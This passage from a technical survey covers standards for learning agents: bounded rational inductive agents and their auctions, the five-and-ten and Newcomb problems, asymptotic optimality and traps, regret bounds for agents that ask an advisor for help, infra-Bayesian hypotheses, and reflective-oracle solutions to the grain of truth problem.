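| Output | A price for every sentence it considers | One choice and one estimate |
| How the program finds it | A search for prices near a fixed point | The highest bid that a hypothesis can afford |
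| What decides gains and losses | Worth in plausible worlds | The reward received |
| Source of funds | A fixed budget for each copy of a trader | An allowance that never ends |

MarketMaker has to find a fixed point because traders' orders depend on the prices it sets. In the auction, each hypothesis submits a single number, and the program only has to find the largest. This doesn't require continuity or checking combinations of truth values.

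The endless allowance reflects a difference between beliefs and choices. LIA can give an untried trader a tiny amount of money, which hardly affects the prices, and let it grow rich if it trades well. But testing a recommendation means acting on it. On AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Oesterheld (2023) gave the example of someone who advises you to exercise more. You can check a person's forecasts without relying on them, but if you ignore the advice to exercise, you never find out whether it was right.

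A BRIA therefore keeps making some bad choices forever, though less and less often. Suppose it must name the highest price it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. According to Oesterheld, the proportion of rounds in which it answers 50 cents will approach 100%, but it will also give every other answer infinitely often. By contrast, a logical inductor's prices for any single sentence converge to a limit.

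BRIAs also lack the coherence that logical inductors gain in the limit. The paper leaves open whether some change to the criterion would provide it. It also conjectures that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor by adding pseudorandom exploration.

### Options with a guaranteed reward

The simplest consequence applies when an option in each round guarantees a certain reward if the agent takes it. If some efficiently computable rule can identify the option and the guaranteed amount in each round, a BRIA's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average guarantee. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises the guaranteed amount. The option always yields the promised reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least the guaranteed amounts, and in the limit a BRIA can't overestimate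 its rewards on average.

This solves the five-and-ten problem, in which a logical inductor could undervalue the $10 forever because no trader profited from the mistake. A BRIA can't reject a promise of $10 forever without testing it. If we count $10 as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5, the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" passes every test, so the agent takes the $10 in a proportion of rounds that approaches 100%.

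The paper presents the same theorem as protection against schemes that extract money. An agent that can always choose a guaranteed payoff will average at least that much in the long run. In the example with the option that pays 0.5, the agent learns to take that option.

Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem adds to the agent's payoff $100 times the predicted probability that it will take the 5. What a BRIA learns depends on how much the predictor can predict. If the predictor runs the agent's program and predicts even its tests, taking the 5 always earns $105 and taking the 10 always earns $10, so the agent learns to take the 5. This agrees with the paper's claim that BRIAs choose well in Newcomb's problem.

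But if the predictor knows only the proportion p of earlier rounds in which the agent took the 5, taking the 10 now guarantees 100p + 10 dollars, and taking the 5 always earns $5 less. By the same theorem, the agent must learn to take the 10. The proportion p then falls toward zero, and the agent ends up with about $10 a round. Garrabrant described this outcome for exploring agents built on logical inductors. So the criterion removes the five-and-ten problem but does not remove this one.

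Many theories of repeated choice instead require low regret, which means the agent should not get much less reward than some fixed alternative would have. The paper rejects this requirement partly because, in some versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent can lower its regret only by lowering its reward.

### Lotteries and digits of π

A similar theorem covers options with random rewards. Suppose one option in each round is a lottery, the draws are independent, and an efficiently computable rule gives each lottery's expected reward. Then, with probability 1, a BRIA's average reward is in the limit at least the average of the lotteries' expected rewards.

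The hypothesis in this proof promises slightly less than the expected reward, for example 49 cents for a lottery worth 50. If it promised exactly 50 cents, its record would drift up and down at random. With the one-cent margin, the record gains a cent per test on average and eventually stays positive, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis forever.

The most important result for logical uncertainty concerns pseudorandom payoffs rather than random ones. Suppose the agent chooses in round t between a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π and a guaranteed payment x, which varies from round to round. If a BRIA can't predict the digits, it learns the sensible policy of taking the bet when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5. The hypothesis "take the payment" forces its estimate of its reward up to at least x, and hypotheses that promise just under 0.5 for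 the bet force the estimate up to at least 0.5. The BRIA can only earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average by following the sensible policy in almost all rounds.

The exact assumption is that no rule that runs within a certain time limit can select in advance infinitely many rounds on which the bet's average reward differs from its expected value. The agent must also run within that limit. Otherwise it could compute the digits and give the good hypothesis "take the bet" a bad record by testing it only when the digit is 0. Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet an assumption of this kind, although they appear to.

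### How long does learning take?

The criterion applies only in the limit. If the problems don't depend on earlier choices, a BRIA would still be a BRIA if its first million choices were changed. But the auction provides more than the criterion requires, as LIA did with its bound on each trader's gains.

A hypothesis that always keeps its promise when the agent follows it never loses money in the auction, so its wealth is at least its total allowance. Once that allowance reaches $1, the hypothesis can always afford its full bid, and the agent never rejects it again. Under the paper's example schedule, hypothesis 2 reaches this point after 137 rounds, hypothesis 3 after about 28,000, and hypothesis 10 after about 10^44.

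Hypothesis 10 needs far fewer rounds, about 2,800, if the allowance in round n is a more generous 1/(√n × i²) dollars. But bad hypotheses also get more money, so over a million rounds the limit on the agent's average overestimation rises from about 0.002 cents to about a third of a cent. As Oesterheld explained to AXRP, handing out money faster lets the agent find good hypotheses sooner, but it then spends more rounds on bad ones.

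Together, these limits give a guarantee after a specific number of rounds. With the generous schedule, the agent's total reward after a million rounds falls short of what hypothesis 10 promised by at most about $6,100 ($2,800 for the waiting time and $3,300 for the allowances), or about 0.6 cents per round.

A logical inductor has no comparable guarantee. The auction differs because it settles every bet in the same round, so a reliable hypothesis never has to wait for a proof. The position of the right hypothesis still matters a great deal. At position one million, the wait is roughly 2.5 × 10^23 rounds even with the generous schedule.

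The bound also applies to an option with a guaranteed reward, but it doesn't apply in the same form to lotteries. A run of bad luck can use up a good hypothesis's money, so a bound for truly random rewards could hold only with high probability. For pseudorandom rewards, the assumption is only about long-run averages. The first billion digits could all be 0 without violating it, so the theorem can't give a time by which its conclusion holds.

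### Games between BRIAs

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other. Each player has a *maximin* value, the highest reward it can guarantee itself with a fixed move, whatever the other player does. In the limit, each BRIA's average reward is at least this value, by the theorem about guaranteed rewards.

The paper's *folk theorem* shows that little else is certain. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin values, there are two BRIAs whose play settles arbitrarily close to that pattern. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such pattern. The usual folk theorems for repeated games rely on players who fear future punishment, but a BRIA considers only its payoff in the present round, so this result must have a different explanation.

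The proof builds the two agents together. Suppose each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The maximin value is 0.3. Both agents always estimate 0.5, and in 90% of rounds they cooperate without counting the round as a test. In the other rounds, one agent tests hypotheses while the other defects. The hypothesis "defect and expect 1" therefore earns 0.3 on every test, and its record keeps getting worse.

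In this construction, the agents also reject the hypothesis "cooperate and expect 0.7", which describes most rounds correctly. They test it only when the other player defects, so it earns 0 in every test. The criterion allows this because an agent may decide which rounds count as tests. The folk theorem therefore shows both that BRIAs can cooperate and that the criterion hardly limits what happens in a game.

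It is less clear how independently built BRIAs would behave. Oesterheld told AXRP that an agent playing an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, since both always make the same move and mutual cooperation gives each a higher reward. Cooperation can break down if hypotheses can base their recommendations on something the other agent's hypotheses don't use, such as a random pixel, because a hypothesis that recommends defecting can then win one agent's auction while the other agent cooperates. Versions of the paper make different assumptions and reach different conclusions, including convergence to a Nash equilibrium. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

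### Rewards, rare decisions and the cost of tests

The theory takes rewards as given, without explaining where they come from or whether they measure anything worth having. The agent must observe each reward immediately. Logical induction also constrains the prices of sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes, but a BRIA's estimates have no similar constraint, because it can test a promise only against a reward it receives.

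The criterion also does little to constrain rare decisions. Suppose an agent chooses well except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it estimates a reward of 1 and takes an option that pays 0. It makes a thousand such mistakes in the first million rounds, but they add only 0.001 to its average overestimation, and that amount keeps shrinking. It rejects no hypothesis in those rounds, because none can promise more than 1. Such an agent can be a BRIA even if its designer cares most about the rare rounds.

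Testing hypotheses also wastes reward, because the agent must sometimes follow one that has done terribly, in case it was merely unlucky. The allowance limits this waste, but it doesn't protect the agent from an action that ruins all its later options.

That danger arises because a BRIA considers only the reward for the current round, which is the theory's most important restriction. If taking a blue box gives a high reward in this round but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 rounds, the agent learns to take it.

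### Extending the auction to plans

One way around this is to treat a whole plan as a single choice. If a task lasts ten steps and then starts over, the options can be complete policies for the ten steps, and the reward can be the total at the end. This doesn't help an agent whose situation never starts over.

On AXRP, Oesterheld suggested another approach, which he had not analyzed in detail. Hypotheses would bid on all future rewards, with later ones counting less. A reward of 1 might be worth 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after. The agent would pay the winner gradually as the rewards came in. But another hypothesis may win control partway through a plan and choose a bad action. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 5% chance of such an interruption, the plan survives only about 60% of the time, so the hypothesis behind it has to bid less.

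*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) places BRIAs in a line of research that began with John Holland's 1985 "bucket brigade" and includes Eric Baum's 1999 Hayek machine. In these older designs, hypotheses sell control to each other. In the paper's general version, programs bid at each step for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, keeps any reward from its own action and receives the next winner's bid.

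Suppose one step opens a door and earns nothing, and the next takes a $1 prize behind it. Once the door is open, a program able to take the prize can pay up to $1 for control. That payment goes to the program that opened the door, which can therefore bid up to $1 for the right to open it. In equilibrium, each program bids the value of the situation it is buying. But this describes only the market's equilibrium, while the BRIA theorem concerns what a program is certain to achieve.

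Resale can also distort the bids. Suppose a coin toss will make a plan worth either $1 or nothing, so that it is worth 50 cents in advance. If a rival can take over the plan for 51 cents after the toss, it will do so only when the plan is worth $1. The first bidder then gets 51 cents half the time and nothing otherwise, so it can't afford to bid more than about 25 cents, and a worse plan may win. Competition between rivals would fix this by driving the resale price up to $1. Banning resale would also fix it, but a rich early bidder could then keep control of a long plan even after someone else had found a better one.

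*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that such auctions can work in practice. It builds one from language-model agents, each with its own instructions, a condition for when it may act, a fixed bid and an account. Each winner pays the previous winner, as in Baum's machine. The system deletes bankrupt agents and creates variations of rich ones. The first time a new agent may act, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so every new agent is tested at least once.

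On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but the average over runs was only 43.9%. The same language model working alone without those limits scored 51.9%, so the auction didn't reliably beat the single model. On questions about company filings, the system's score rose from 45% to 60% after 30 training tasks, compared with 50% for agents that debated each other.

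Qi and colleagues generalize Baum's machine but do not implement the BRIA criterion. Their version guarantees only one test, whereas a BRIA may need infinitely many, and it doesn't give an endless allowance to an agent that goes bankrupt through bad luck. As of December 2026, no published theorem seems to extend the BRIA criterion to plans over many rounds.

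## What other standards for whole agents can a program meet?

A BRIA considers only the reward of the current round. Other standards cover agents whose actions change what they can do later. The usual one in learning theory is low *regret*. An agent's regret after T rounds in some environment is

(expected total reward of the best policy for that environment) − (expected total reward of the agent).

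Some regret is normal because the agent has to learn about its environment, while the best policy suits it from the first round. The standard requires regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

### Two doors

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example to show that no agent can meet this standard everywhere. Put in terms of doors, suppose an agent must go through either a left or a right door every day. One door pays $1 and leads back to the start. The other leads to a locked room where the agent never earns anything again. The agent cannot tell in advance which is which.

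Suppose the agent goes left on the first day with probability p. If the left door is the bad one, its regret after T days is at least pT dollars. If the right door is the bad one, its regret is at least (1 − p)T dollars. One of these is at least T/2, so even with unlimited computing power, the agent loses at least $500 on average over 1,000 days in one of the two worlds. Going through the bad door is a *trap*, an action that permanently rules out high reward.

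A standard that an agent can meet must therefore either demand less or leave out some worlds. Kosoy describes two common ways to leave worlds out. One is to assume there are no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes and either restart the world after each one or not count earlier traps against the agent in later episodes. Algorithms designed this way often try actions at random, and in a world with traps they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

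### Doing well from here on

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) sets a weaker standard. It compares the agent with the best policy that starts from the agent's present situation, however the agent got there. Let V be the value of the agent's future rewards and V* the highest value it could still achieve. Both discount later rewards, for example by a factor of 0.9 per day.

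An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if V* − V shrinks to zero in each of them. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of V* − V over time shrinks to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up shrinks to zero.

No program meets even the weak version for the class of all computable environments. The proof resembles the one for predictors. An environment can run a copy of the program and pay $1 a day only for the action that the program doesn't choose. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) notes that a similar argument works for programs that make random choices. The environment can calculate the program's probabilities and pay for an action that the program takes at most about half the time.

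Lattimore and Hutter also describe a policy that meets the weak version but that no program can carry out. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, finds the first that fits everything observed so far, and acts optimally for that one. On day n it also has a 1/n chance of starting to explore, which means acting at random for about log n days. These bursts have to get longer because some rewards appear only after a long run of the right actions. The policy keeps exploring forever, but on only about a hundred of the first million days.

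This works if the discount factor is constant, but not for every way of discounting. Suppose day k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). On day t, half of the remaining weight lies beyond day 2t, so it could be worth doing something unrewarding for t days if that unlocked a higher reward afterward. Repeatedly ruling out such possibilities would take up a fixed share of the agent's time. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal with these weights.

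The strong version is out of reach for any policy that makes no random choices, at least with computable discounting. Such a policy would eventually have to stop exploring for long stretches, and it would then miss a reward that only a long stretch of exploration could unlock. Random choices help:

- Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent that draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The expected gap between V* and V shrinks to zero.
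- Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, meets the strong version. It explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and this probability falls to zero as it runs out of things to learn.
- *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves an approximate version of strong optimality for an agent that predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. The proof assumes that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

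Inq is not computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a weakly optimal policy that is limit-computable.

A program can meet the standard for a smaller class of environments. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a program with a source of random numbers can carry out their policy if the environments in the class are all computable and another program can list them. Limiting the class to environments that run in polynomial time should be enough, because the trick that TradingFirm uses to list the efficiently computable traders also works for these environments. Asymptotic optimality is then much like logical induction, in that no program can achieve it against all programs but a slower program can achieve it against fast ones.

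The guarantee also holds only in the limit. Leike and colleagues prove no rate of convergence and think a concrete rate is probably impossible for classes this broad.

### Why the standard is dangerous

An agent that goes through the bad door on the first day is asymptotically optimal from the second day on, even though it earns nothing, because no policy could earn more from inside the locked room. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can meet their standard by walking into a "hell" from which it can't escape.

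Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a version of this for strongly optimal agents. If the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum, then any given event is certain either to happen or to eventually become inaccessible to the agent.

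This is because such an agent must keep trying everything. If some plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. It can escape destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this being incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world normally has that ability.

Exploration can sacrifice a lot of reward even without traps. In an example like one that Leike and colleagues give, an agent has 1,001 levers. The first always pays 99.9 cents, one of the others pays $1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that always pulls the first lever earns $1 less than it would with the best lever. The agent that draws environments at random tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, which costs it about $500. It then earns a tenth of a cent more per round than the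 first agent, so it needs about 500,000 more rounds to catch up.

Leike and colleagues do show that their agent has low regret if the environment is *recoverable*. In such an environment, an agent can behave as badly as possible for t days, then switch to the best policy and have nearly as good a future as if it had always followed that policy. The difference shrinks to zero as t grows. The two-door example fails this condition on the first day.

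### A regret bound for an agent that can ask

Kosoy's research program, the learning-theoretic agenda, uses regret bounds as its basic standard for agents. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* proves a regret bound for worlds with traps. In each round, the agent can act or let an advisor act for it, and it observes what the advisor does and what happens next.

The bound has several assumptions:

- The agent has N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both the world and how the advisor behaves in it.
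- There are finitely many states, which the agent can observe, and A possible actions. The agent knows the reward for every state.
- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run. In every state, it has a probability above ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.
- The agent discounts by a factor γ per round, so it plans about H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. H is at least N² × ln N × max(1/ε, A) / (τ + 1)³ and large enough that the best long-run actions are also the best ones at this discount factor. Here τ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be, averaged over the hypotheses.

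Under these assumptions, there is a policy whose regret is below

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1) / H]^(1/4)

whichever hypothesis is true. Regret here is an average on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is a fixed constant. An agent that plans 16 times as far ahead has half the bound, and the number of times it needs to ask for help roughly doubles.

In Kosoy's explicit algorithm, the agent regularly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent lets the advisor act.

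In the two-door example, the agent asks for help on the first day. Suppose the advisor goes left. The advisor would never do that if the left door were the bad one, so the agent can rule out that hypothesis and use the left door from then on without asking again.

Unlike asymptotic optimality, this standard gives a numerical bound for a definite horizon, and an explicit program meets it. But the bound can be large unless the agent plans very far ahead. Suppose there are 2 hypotheses and 2 actions, ε is 0.1, and τ and C are both 1. The bound falls to 0.1 when the agent plans about 11 million rounds ahead. With 10 hypotheses, that rises to about 550 billion rounds. The designer must also choose the horizon first and set the algorithm's parameters to match.

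Asking for help can also work when the agent has to avoid even one disaster rather than earn a good average. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs together. A low average risk is not enough, because with a 0.1% risk per round, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is only about 37%.

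Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either ask a mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help can both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) likewise requires the total regret to approach zero, not just the average. As in Kosoy's theorem, the algorithm's parameters depend on the number of rounds, which is fixed in advance.

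Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, also leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. This goal is more modest than matching the best possible policy, but the agent can pursue it without trying everything.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy's theorem requires one of the agent's hypotheses to describe the world completely, which is a strong assumption for an agent much smaller than its world. Since 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified by assigning each action a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in its set.

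For example, one hypothesis might be that slot machine A has a 40% to 60% chance of paying $1 each round and machine B has a 30% to 90% chance. The chances can change every round within these limits, even in response to what the agent has done. In the worst case, A pays an average of 40 cents per round and B pays 30 cents, so the best policy is to play A. If this hypothesis is true, regret is the shortfall from 40 cents per round.

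An agent that always plays A has no regret by this measure, even if B gives a reward 90% of the time. This standard requires less reward than ordinary regret does, but the hypothesis only has to get the limits right. The theorem about BRIAs and options with a guaranteed reward is similar.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) covers repeated choices like this one, in which the agent doesn't know at first which hypothesis is true. It proves that if the designer knows the number of rounds n in advance, the agent can keep its total expected regret to the order of √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret therefore takes about four times as many rounds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a more general theory that also covers some forms of reinforcement learning, and determines for which problems average regret can shrink as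 a power of the number of rounds.

Unlike the logical induction criterion, these bounds give guarantees at finite times. It is less clear how much computing an algorithm needs to meet them. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* leaves open when a low-regret algorithm can run efficiently, and Appel and Kosoy don't address efficiency.

### Agents that reason about agents like themselves

A complete hypothesis is especially hard to find when the world contains other agents of the same kind. Two agents that try to predict each other by running each other's programs never finish, because each simulation contains another.

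Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play roughly a Nash equilibrium if they choose the best replies to their beliefs and those beliefs contain a *grain of truth*. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

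*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One set of strategies contains "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for each t, along with the version that never defects first. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set, so the set contains a grain of truth. Adding "do whatever the other player did last" removes this property, because the best reply may then be a strategy outside the set.

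Their solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an idea from *Reflective Oracles* (2015). The oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Random answers let the oracle handle self-reference. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, where random answers are allowed. Similarly, a logical inductor's price settles near 50 cents for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price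 is below 50 cents.

An agent with access to the oracle can also find best replies. To compare two actions with values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half. If the two values are equal, either answer is fine. Such ties were one of the obstacles that kept AIXI from being limit-computable.

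The strategies that programs can carry out with the oracle's help include every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the whole class. That solves the grain of truth problem, but it doesn't ensure good play when the agents also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe a game where two players each show a coin, and the first player wins if the coins match. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could win them all. But if both players start out nearly certain that departing from these patterns will bring them zero reward forever, neither does so, and they never get the evidence that would correct them, just like the agent that always takes the $5.

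Agents that draw environments at random from their beliefs avoid this. Leike and colleagues (2016) showed that, in any computable game, the probability that such an agent's strategy is within a small margin of the best reply approaches 1. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues improve the proofs. They also say that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one for players who know the game and don't explore artificially.

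These strategies are limit-computable, because a program can search for a reflective oracle by making increasingly detailed guesses and backtracking when one is inconsistent. The guesses converge to an oracle, but no program can compute one exactly. If one could, another program could compute the oracle's answer about its own behavior and do the opposite. A real agent would have to act on guesses that haven't converged. The theorems don't cover that agent, and they don't establish how long the players take to reach an equilibrium.

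They also require all players to use the same oracle, because different oracles may break ties differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the same oracles. Its self-predicting agents have a prior that favors worlds with short descriptions. A world with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents, so the agents expect some similarity from the start. Each agent's choice can therefore be evidence about what the others will do.

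The paper proves that agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*. In these equilibria, every agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. This is a weaker standard than choosing well, since an agent can still be wrong about actions it never takes. The agents with the most general prior depend on a reflective oracle, so no program can implement them.

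### Where the rewards come from

All of these standards take rewards as given. Lattimore and Hutter want an agent that can learn any task people might assign it, and their definitions apply equally to useful and harmful tasks. If someone replaced a factory's reward for output with a reward for pollution, the theorems would still apply. A program pursuing a bad goal could therefore meet any of these standards that programs can meet.

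An advisor doesn't remove this problem. Kosoy's theorem uses the same reward function to define the agent's regret and to determine which actions are traps. A disaster that doesn't lower the reward isn't a trap in this sense, so an advisor could lead the agent into it and still satisfy the theorem's assumptions.
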